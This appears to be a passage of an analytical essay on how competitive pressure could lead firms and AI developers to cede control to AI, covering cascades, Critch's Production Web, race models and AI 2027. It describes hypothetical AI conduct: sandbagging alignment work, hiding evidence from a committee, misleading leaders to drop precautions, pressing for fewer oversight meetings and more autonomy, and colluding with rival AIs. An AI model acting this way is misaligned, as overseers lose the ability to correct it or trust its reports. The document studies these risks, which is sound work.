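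Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms that give up too much control to do badly in the market, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of its competitors. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, but three companies are a small sample, and a regulator, not customers, took away Cruise's licence. They accept that races to cut safety have been common, citing steamboats, mines and meatpacking, and say these races happen when firms can leave others to bear the harm from accidents. In the threshold model, too, firms leave harm to outsiders out of their decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulation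 suited to each industry.

They agree with the competition argument on one point. If a person has to approve every AI decision, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either approves decisions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They recommend audits, monitoring, and limits on what a system can access. The pump maker could let its system price spare parts on its own, cap its daily spending, and have separate software stop it if its bids fall outside the usual range. The firm would no longer approve small decisions but could still stop the system.

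Critics have challenged the argument on several grounds. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI resembles past technologies. Another post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresaw chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. If that counts as normal technology, the term could cover companies that AI runs in practice, though not officially.

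Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote about the ascended economy, puts more weight on AI that improves itself, which could advance faster than any forecast based on past technologies would predict. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the main obstacles to deploying powerful AI are outside the technology, so a better design wouldn't remove them. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself.

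The claim that markets favour human control also has a gap. Customers leave a supplier whose AI makes bad pumps or misses deliveries because they can see the result, but they have no reason to leave one whose AI delivers on time and has become impossible to overrule. The market therefore guards against incompetent AI managers, but gives less protection as they improve. A misaligned AI that wanted more orders would be especially careful to keep customers happy.

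So far, 2026 has mostly gone as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Use of AI has grown quickly, reported gains are small, and the companies that AI agents tried to run alone mostly lost money. They also made a narrower prediction, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That is in more doubt, because AI has since beaten professional fundraisers in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that small donations are weak evidence about persuasion when the stakes are high.

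### Who warns firms about falling behind

Most people who warn firms about falling behind make a milder version of the competition argument. They say that a firm will lose if it doesn't use AI, but they don't say that AI should make the firm's decisions.

BCG comes closest to the full version of this claim. In its article, it asks the reader to imagine being an executive at an insurance company on the morning that a rival with no human employees launches. The rival offers premiums 50% lower and settles claims in minutes, and within hours the executive's company has lost much of its stock market value. The numbers are invented, and the 50% price cut is hard to believe. Insurers typically pay out more than half of their premiums in claims, so an insurer with no payroll still couldn't halve its prices unless it also paid out less.

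BCG says that no true AI-only firm exists yet and that it doesn't know whether one will appear in five years or fifteen. It also warns of job losses, misaligned AI and people losing control of large parts of the economy. Still, it advises companies to rebuild their main processes around autonomous agents, because relying on human strengths alone would be "an uphill battle". It also suggests looking for work that people still do better, such as building trust with customers, but expects AI to erode many of those advantages over time. A company that took this advice would be a natural client for BCG. The article begins with a forecast from Microsoft, which sells AI agents, that within five years every organisation will have started becoming a "frontier firm", in which agents do the work and people oversee them.

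In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, Ryan McManus tells cautious executives that their competitors won't wait. McManus runs a company that advises boards on AI and heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors. He cites a survey in which 65% of public company directors said AI was the top issue on their board's agenda. That figure shows how much attention boards give to AI, but not whether they fear being left behind.

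IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, asked about that fear more directly in its 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives. 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. The chief executives also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM benefits from publishing the first figure, which encourages other executives to keep up, but the second hardly helps it sell AI. The question about falling behind covered technology in general, so it didn't measure how many chief executives would hand over decisions out of the same fear.

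All these advisers earn money when firms act, and few companies earn money by advising firms to wait. The advisers may still be right, but a board will hear the case for hurrying far more often than the case for waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another reason the warnings feel so urgent. Because internet access was once expensive and slow, people had years before they had to decide whether to use it. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them and hear that they will be left behind if they don't.

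### How a practice spreads without proof

Firms can copy one another even if nobody is selling them anything, because each treats the others' choices as evidence. Economists call this an informational cascade.

Suppose AI management is bad for pump makers, but each firm starts out thinking it is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm runs its own trial, which gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. The firms decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each can see what earlier firms chose but not their trial results, and it follows its own trial if the evidence is evenly balanced.

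There is a 16% chance that the first two trials both mislead, so that both firms adopt. The third firm infers that both trials went well, and it adopts even if its own trial goes badly, because two good results outweigh one bad one. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third firm's choice, which would have been the same either way, so it and every later firm are in the same position. If the first two firms choose differently, their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. In a long line of firms, the industry settles on AI management about 31% of the time, although most trials would have shown that it was a mistake. If a hundred firms had instead published their trial results, there would have been about a 97% chance that most of the results were correct.

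A rival's decision changes how much a firm earns by adopting in the coordination game, but in a cascade it changes only what the firm believes. Both can happen at once, because each firm that adopts by mistake also raises the share of adopters and brings the next firm closer to its adoption threshold. A board told that forty companies have adopted AI management should therefore ask how many of them measured the results. Executives' careers add to the pressure, since a chief executive who fails doing what everyone else did will probably get less blame than one who fails alone.

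Mike Masnick describes what looks like imitation among chief executives in Techdirt's *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* (2026). Within three months, people forwarded him company-wide emails from four chief executives. All four said roughly that AI is amazing and that everyone must start using it immediately or look for another job. A few companies ranked employees by how much AI they used, which rewards wasteful use. Masnick thinks AI tools are powerful when people choose to use them, but that nobody learns to use them well under orders. Four emails sent to a critic are a small and selective sample, and the executives may have reached the same conclusion independently.

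Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box and an AI enthusiast, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on imitation. He argues that chief executives are too far from the final stages of the work. They see AI draft a contract in a minute, but they don't have to check its terms or reconcile it with the company's earlier contracts. If he is right, the people with the authority to hand over control are among those most likely to overrate what AI can do. Directors are even further from the work and may be even worse placed to judge.

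Moving too early can also hurt a firm. In a commentary urging companies to speed up, McManus describes how Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems that were meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems fell short, and Ford lost time and money. It then rehired experienced engineers, who trained the systems and taught younger staff, and it has since returned to the top of an industry ranking for vehicle quality. Ford could correct the mistake because people who still knew how to do the work were willing to come back.

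## How advice becomes control

The pump maker could reach a point where nobody who knows the work is left to call back, even though its board never voted for that. The table shows five stages on the way there, with invented times and costs.

| Stage | What people do with a bid | Time to answer a tender | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Estimators price it themselves and compare their figure with the system's | Nine days | Nothing |
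| Default acceptance | A manager reads the system's bid and signs unless something looks wrong | One day | A few weeks of practice |
| Approval in bulk | A manager signs the day's bids and orders as a single list | Twelve hours | A year of hiring and training |
| Approval of exceptions | A manager sees only what falls outside set limits | Four hours | The same, plus broken supply contracts |
| Approval in name | The board approves the system's annual plan | One hour | A year's orders |

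At the advice stage, the firm has both the system's price and its own estimators' price for every contract, and the gap between them is its best information about how good the system is. When managers start accepting the system's price by default, the estimators stop working out their own. This saves eight days on each tender, the biggest saving in the table. The firm can still see which bids it lost, but not what its own people would have charged. Managers now have to give a reason for changing the system's price but not for accepting it.

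Managers start approving decisions in bulk when the system also takes on small ones, such as spare-part prices, purchase orders and shifts. Suppose it makes 300 of these a day and a manager spends half an hour reviewing the list. At six seconds each, she might notice an unfamiliar supplier, but she can't tell whether any particular order was sensible. The estimators have little work left, so they retire or move to other jobs.

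At the next stage, the system refers an order to a manager only if it exceeds $50,000. Forty orders of $20,000 with the same foundry then commit the pump maker to $800,000 without anyone seeing them. The system has followed this rule, but the firm now depends on a foundry that no manager chose. Other companies also make it harder to go back to having managers approve each order. A steel supplier with its own AI manager gives 3% off to buyers who confirm within ten minutes, and the pump maker has priced that discount into two years of bids.

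By the last stage, the system writes the annual plan, the report on the previous plan's results and the answers to the directors' questions. The directors can vote the plan down, but nobody at the firm could write a replacement.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have control, a board must be able to change its goals. It also needs a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit its own. The pump maker gives up most of the deciding at the second stage and most of the observing by the fourth, and it loses capacity each time an experienced person leaves. The directors keep the power to set goals longest. Even at the end, they could order the system to put profit before growth, but they would have to rely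 on the system's own report that it had done so.

The directors could have a good reason for every step and still leave the firm worse off, because the cost of going back doesn't appear in the accounts until the firm tries to do it. Suppose the last step adds $1 million a year to profits but raises the cost of going back from $10 million to $60 million. If there is a 5% chance each year that the firm will need to go back, the extra $50 million amounts to an expected cost of $2.5 million a year. That is more than the step earns, so the board should refuse it.

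### How firms oversee AI agents now

Most firms that use AI are probably still at the first two stages, since two-thirds of those in the Census Bureau's working paper used it only to help people with their tasks. Some have begun to treat AI agents as colleagues. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026), nearly one in four of the more than 1,200 managers and executives in a *Harvard Business Review* study said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart.

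Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from BCG tested whether calling an AI an employee affects how well managers check its work. They gave 1,200 finance and personnel managers identical documents and told them that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee. At companies that already had AI agents on their organization charts, managers caught 16% fewer errors when they believed an AI employee had written the document than when they believed a tool had. Managers who read the AI employee's work were also 44% more likely to pass it on for further review than to check it themselves. Wiles thinks the label changes who seems responsible for an error. The 16% figure applies only to companies with agents on their charts, which may differ from others in many ways. But at a firm where each manager expects the next one to check, several managers could approve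 a document without any of them reading it closely.

Outsiders can see very little of how big companies oversee AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, and estimates that 62% of the largest thousand acknowledge no AI risk at all in public. Almost none mention competitive dynamics, defined as developers and states racing to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety. A company may manage a risk carefully without writing about it, so these figures measure disclosure better than oversight. But a director who wants to know how other firms supervise their AI won't find out from annual reports.

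### The Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes what might happen if firms everywhere went through these stages. In his "management first" version, several software companies sell a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff for them and even settle quarrels. Companies that keep making decisions without it fall behind.

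In Critch's scenario, automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with each other, at first in materials, property, construction and utilities. Factories that can build almost anything join them. Eventually these companies, called the production web, need nothing from outsiders. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant, and within a few years nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

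For a while people live very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts don't help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies use up the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen, and humanity dies out.

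Critch retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers automate theirs, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the bank version, countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries that have none. People die out in every version. Critch argues that competition rewards whoever automates the next function, so stopping one company or correcting one AI system would mostly change who does the automating.

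### Would a loyal AI warn the board?

The story doesn't explain why the companies' owners accept this. In the comments below the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Critch why each company's AI would maximise production if it shared its shareholders' aims. A loyal AI, he argued, would make the same trades just as efficiently and give the profits to shareholders, who could spend them on protecting their food and air. He also asked why an AI that foresaw a disaster wouldn't warn the board.

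Critch argued that a company's board would eventually tell its AI chief executive to stop checking in. In this scenario, the directors at first meet regularly with the AI so that they can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The AI may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because of competition law.

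Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The same arithmetic shows why meetings matter at the pump maker. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of the match between what the firm does and what its owners want, and each meeting restores the match completely. The match never falls below 99% if there is a meeting every 100 decisions, but it falls to 37% if there is one every 10,000. Real errors would partly cancel out, making the drift smaller, unless they all leaned the same way, as they would in a system with a slight preference for growth.

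Christiano replied that a system like this is misaligned, because it keeps the directors happy from day to day while moving away from what they really want. Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining meetings that involve different amounts of work. If a few people could correct the AI in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the main failure is that nobody held the meeting. If correcting it would take much of the effort that went into training it, the AI itself is the main problem.

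Christiano is right that a loyal AI can send the board a warning in seconds, however rarely they meet. But Critch's AI does warn its directors, and they overrule it because slowing down alone would put their firm at a competitive disadvantage. That part of Critch's argument still holds because it needs only the coordination trap from the threshold model. A loyal AI could tell every board about the trap and still not get any of them out of it, though it might be good at drafting an agreement that would.

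Critch's claim that shareholders lose the proceeds is weaker. He argued that businesses that aim only to acquire more will outcompete those whose owners also want other things. Christiano thought that wanting other things was a tiny handicap. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.) Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run but feared that ruthless firms could gain a decisive lead early on. Christiano also asked how the production-focused parts of rival economies would cooperate against the people they were supposed to serve. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less, but such a deal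 would make both sets of owners richer.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, doubted that governments would stand by. The major powers regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction, he wrote, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by giving up control of their technology. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

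Loyalty to shareholders can't prevent harm to outsiders, which firms in the threshold model also ignored. Critch's story would be more convincing if its victims owned no shares.

An AI that is misaligned from the start poses a different problem from the one Critch describes. His system drifts because the meetings stop, so resuming them would help. A system whose goal was always a bigger order book, and which knows that the directors want profit, could behave well at every meeting and badly in between. It would have a reason to recommend fewer meetings, and could truthfully say that they slow the firm down. The directors would need ways to examine it that don't rely on what it tells them.

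### When firms no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose out even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. They think the economy now serves people fairly well largely because it can't run without them. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what those people need.

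Besides competition between firms, Kulveit and colleagues list other incentives to use AI instead of people. Firms can copy AI agents instead of training people, as BCG also noted, so investors will favour firms that grow that way. Regulation adds to the incentive, because an employer has to pay social security contributions and follow wage and safety rules for each person it hires, and hardly any of this applies to an AI system.

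The third incentive, falling investment in human skill, could take effect before the AI works well. A school leaver who expects AI to be pricing pumps in five years won't train as an estimator, and the firm won't pay for the course. Five years later the firm has no estimators and has to use the AI, even if it prices pumps badly. The pump maker's managers would depend on the system because of a forecast, without having gone through the five stages.

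In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or state payments but make a shrinking proportion of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical board that tries to change direction against its AI's advice. The company's share price plunges because the AI had a far better strategy. Nobody has deceived the directors, and they can still overrule the AI, but investors punish them when they do.

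The same profile lists objections: advanced AI might help people solve the problem, a gradual loss of influence may never become a catastrophe unless some AI is actively scheming, and people might live well in a society run by benevolent AI. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

The first objection is essentially Shulman's, and it is strong for people who own AI systems or have something to bargain with. A dismissed estimator with no shares mainly has a vote. How much that vote matters would depend on whether governments still answered to citizens once they relied on taxing AI profits instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect that governments would have little incentive to do so. Their argument is more plausible than Critch's in one respect, because it only requires workers to lose their leverage over owners and governments, not owners to lose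 control of their companies.

### A history in which boards stay human

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Looking back from 2041* starts from similar pressures and reaches a much calmer result. It is an imagined history, which its author says isn't a prediction. In the 2020s, companies reorganise work so that specialised AI tools can do more of it. In the early 2030s, they begin using AI to decide what else to automate. People monitor these systems closely at first, then automate most of the monitoring. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, but over the next few years many firms end up with a human board, some human staff and effectively nobody in between. Companies that adopt slowly go out of business in the middle and late 2030s because they can't match their rivals' prices.

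Nearly every country in the story still requires human directors, but those directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work, and AI systems propose most new companies. By 2041, the catastrophe many people feared hasn't happened. Automated firms cause less of the harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced. Some still break the law systematically. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make AI suppliers liable for helping them. A grey market of small suppliers then emerges to serve firms that want AI with fewer ethical limits.

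The competition argument holds in this history, since firms that hold back do fail, but AI does not take over. The main difference from the Production Web is that governments keep up well enough to break monopolies and punish suppliers. The AI systems also mostly do brief, specialised jobs, so few have long-term plans that could conflict with their owners'. The assumption that they do such jobs looks less safe now that companies such as Andon Labs let a single agent run a shop for months.

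Counting lawsuits is also a lenient test. Critch's companies would pass it for years because their customers would have nothing to sue over. Cotton-Barratt's history ends while AI is speeding up research, perhaps to ten times its pace at the turn of the century, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement lasts.

### What company law protects

Some laws already require humans on company boards. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and German law requires every member of a stock corporation's management board to be human.

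These rules protect formal authority by ensuring that somebody can sign for the company, appear in court and go to prison. They don't govern how directors make decisions, so the pump maker complies with them at all five stages.

Directors' duties come closer to effective control. British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a director who approved 300 decisions in half an hour would have trouble showing either. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to experts as persons, so it doesn't obviously cover advice directly from an AI system. It probably does cover an AI system's report that a finance chief presents to the board, which is how most such advice would arrive.

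American courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on good information. This makes it fairly safe for a board to refuse AI management, even if a briefing claims that its duty to shareholders requires accepting it. It also protects a board that hands over control after a process that looks careful, and an AI system can prepare excellent documentation for such a process. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites a proposal by the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher that courts should apply different levels of scrutiny to boards' use of AI in decision-making.

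In British law, a person without the title of director whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow is called a shadow director, and has many of a director's duties. An AI system isn't a legal person, so the pump maker's system can't be a shadow director, even if the board always follows its instructions.

Several American states have considered barring AI from leadership positions in companies. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors, managers or in similar roles, and would void any such appointment. According to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, Representative Thad Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025, and a House committee heard testimony that October and November. Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page shows no committee report or vote. The bill is unlikely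 to become law this year. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for passing AI rules of any kind.

The ban on appointments wouldn't affect the pump maker, because its system has never had a title, but the bill's oversight requirement might. Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. They couldn't escape liability by labelling a system "aligned". The bill doesn't define proper oversight, so a court would have to decide whether a manager who signs a list of 300 decisions is providing it.

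The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains a similar ban on AI officers and directors. Tennessee's law doesn't go as far, but it has passed. According to FastDemocracy, the state code's definition of "person" has excluded AI, algorithms and machines of any type since April 2026. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

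California instead regulates particular decisions, whoever holds the title. Under laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports. They must also disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. A rule like the first would apply to the pump maker at the later stages, when its system can dismiss staff. Its effect depends on the word "solely", because a manager who clicks "approve" without reading the file has arguably taken part in the decision. Legislators presumably intended the kind of review that took place at Andon Labs, where people examined the case before acting on Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee in San Francisco.

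### Diella, a minister without a ministry

Albania, unlike the pump maker, gave an AI system a grand title but very little power. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, as a cabinet member in charge of all public procurement. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes and threats and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

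The legal position of Diella, Albania's AI-generated "minister", was vague from the start. When reporters asked President Bajram Begaj whether the appointment violated the constitution, he avoided calling it a ministerial post. Analysts said Begaj's decree gave Prime Minister Rama authority over Diella's "creation and functioning", according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. Rama therefore held the formal authority, but whoever built and ran the system could determine what it did.

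Nearly a year later, Diella was not yet working on tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Rama expects it to help evaluate them "eventually". Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. If they are right, corrupt officials were in charge of an AI that can't take a bribe. Separately, the actor Anila Bisha has gone to court over the use of her image and voice for Diella, DW reports. She says that she lent them for a year to a chatbot that guides citizens through public services, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister.

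A rule against AI ministers would have stopped Diella's appointment but changed almost nothing about how Albania's government buys goods and services. The pump maker's system, which has no title, would control a far larger share of its company's spending than Diella does of Albania's.

### Companies without owners

Boards answer to shareholders, so a company's owners could in principle step in after its directors have lost effective control. Fagan asks what happens if nobody knows who the owners are. Owners delegate to managers, he writes, because managers can respond to events that the rules don't cover. Where a machine can calculate the right decision, that flexibility is worth less, and a human manager becomes more like a trustee, who looks after property but makes few business decisions. Fagan notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances still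 change unpredictably.

A newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for by itself would keep publishing and earning money even if the record of its ownership disappeared. Some owners might lose the record deliberately, because the state can't easily tax a business whose owner it can't find. An ownerless tax-filing service could then undercut one that pays its taxes, and customers who saw no other difference would pick the cheaper one. Here competitive pressure acts on owners instead of managers.

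Fagan thinks old property rules could deal with much of this. If investigators can trace an AI system to its creator, the creator should own it. If they can't, he proposes giving it to the first party that gains access and takes custody, much as the law treats abandoned goods, and paying a bounty if nobody wants it. The new owner would then have a reason to maintain the system and would owe the tax.

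This would work for a newsletter, but at a company as large as the pump maker, whoever first gained access would inherit contracts, debts and a business that no living person had ever managed. If the system were misaligned and guarded its own passwords, people might never gain access.

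## The same argument inside companies that build AI

The pump maker's AI supplier may be a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Like the pump maker, such a developer has rivals and a nervous board, but it has more reason to take the competition argument seriously.

One reason is that its product speeds up its own research. An AI system that is good at AI research helps its developer build the next system, whereas a good pricing system doesn't help the pump maker invent a better one. A small lead in AI can therefore grow. *AI 2027*, a fictional history of a race to superintelligence that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, gives an example. In August 2027, AI makes research 25 times as fast at the leading American company and 10 times as fast at a Chinese rival two months behind, so each month the leader does about two years' worth of research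 and the rival does ten months' worth. A lead can also shrink suddenly, and the rival in the story got within two months of the leader partly by stealing one of its models.

A developer that expects leads to grow will be very afraid of falling behind. In the threshold model, *L* was what a firm lost by holding back after all its rivals had adopted AI management. For the pump maker, *L* is a share of its contracts, many of which will come up for tender again. Executives who believe that the first company to build superintelligence wins for good will set *L* at nearly everything their company has, and almost any loss from weaker control will then look acceptable to them.

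A developer also has trouble getting independent advice. The pump maker can hire an outside engineer to test its system, but at a developer, the AI under suspicion may write the code, run the experiments, guard the network and help design the tests. A safety team that wants the company to slow down may need that AI's help to make its case.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Researchers call the tendency of rivals to cut caution for fear of falling behind "race dynamics". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much caution would disappear in a simple race. (Shulman is the researcher who later argued with Critch about the Production Web.)

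Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds another winning. A team doesn't care who builds the AI if its *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its *e* is 1.

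If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety level more than *D* below the leader's. That is worth doing only if the leader's safety level is above *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, the highest level that won't tempt the second team to overtake, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. The second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1, which would be worth about 0.1 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.1, because the leader has a 20% chance of succeeding and the second team values that success at 0.5, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, and the second team gets 0.4 whether it overtakes or stays behind. The chance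 of disaster falls from 80% to 50%, although neither team has become better at building AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts about each other. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
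|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak enough to need a gamble or that a rival is close behind. Full information can be safer or more dangerous than private information, depending on the circumstances, but private information is usually safer when enmity is at its highest. More teams generally mean more danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities run from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

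In a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, unlike in the first, information can make a race safer. Teams take more risks when they learn they are close together, but fewer when they learn they are far apart. The first model also leaves out what happens before the race ends. A real developer whose careless product hurts people may lose customers or its licence, as Cruise did with its self-driving cars.

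The first model doesn't include advisers, so this example of what one could do is inferred from its formula. Suppose the true lead is 0.1 and the true enmity is 0.2, so the leader should choose a safety level of 0.5. If an adviser persuades the leader that it is only 0.05 ahead, it will choose 0.25. If the adviser also persuades it that the second team minds losing twice as much as it does, it will choose 0.125. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from 50% to 87.5%. A misaligned adviser would have a motive to mislead the leader this way, because some of the abandoned precautions would be the ones meant to catch it.

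Executives would find such claims hard to check. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival's latest product therefore reveals little about how close the rival is.

### Who invokes the rival in *AI 2027*

The leading company in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, and its main rival is the Chinese company DeepCent. In June 2027 OpenBrain starts taking strategic advice from its model Agent-3 on matters such as how to divide up resources and handle the government. Staff are sceptical at first but defer to it more as it builds a good record on short-term decisions, much as the pump maker's directors came to trust a system that had forecast orders well. Agent-3 is less useful when results are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they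 want to hear.

By September, a stronger model called Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily work and runs its cybersecurity. OpenBrain's staff now relate to Agent-4 roughly as a board of directors relates to a company. Then Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3.

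In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the race continues, and both people and AI systems cite China as a reason not to stop.

| Date in the story | Who invokes the rival | What they want | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Executives and some researchers | To keep using Agent-4 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep it |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed | More autonomy, which it could use to win the arms race | The committee grants it |
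| November 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | To turn down China's offer of a treaty | The president agrees |
| 2028 | Agent-5 in Washington and Chinese AI systems in Beijing | A bigger role in the armed forces | Both countries build weapons in zones that AI plans |

The October vote matters most, and in the story only humans argue for continuing. Executives tell the committee of company managers and government officials that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and better monitoring so the company can proceed at almost full speed. The quick fixes that follow make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem.

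Agent-5 then has an easy job, because the committee had already decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It makes sure the committee never sees alarming evidence, and it prepares demonstrations of what it could do with more freedom. The pressure on individuals comes from other people. Those who refuse to use Agent-5 get a reputation as luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who do use it overtake them. Agent-5 itself is always polite about them.

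By 2028 an AI system is making the full argument. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, and promises them weapons that can resist these. The commanders set aside their discomfort about removing people from military decisions. Chinese AI systems make the same argument to their own government, after secretly agreeing with Agent-5 to support each other against humans. A second opinion from another developer's system would help the pump maker, but it would be worthless here because the two systems are working together.

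In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question copies of Agent-4 that can't communicate with each other, the copies tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. The first safer replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so DeepCent starts to catch up. The president responds by moving most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the race model's terms, the government allows more caution by increasing *D*. *AI 2027* says that this ending isn't a recommendation.

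*AI 2027* is a story, so it can't be evidence that an AI system would behave this way. Its order of events is still plausible, because a committee under pressure can see that a rival is close without an AI system pointing it out. If events happen in that order, the best chance to stop comes before the AI has learned to argue, and depends mostly on how people respond to each other.

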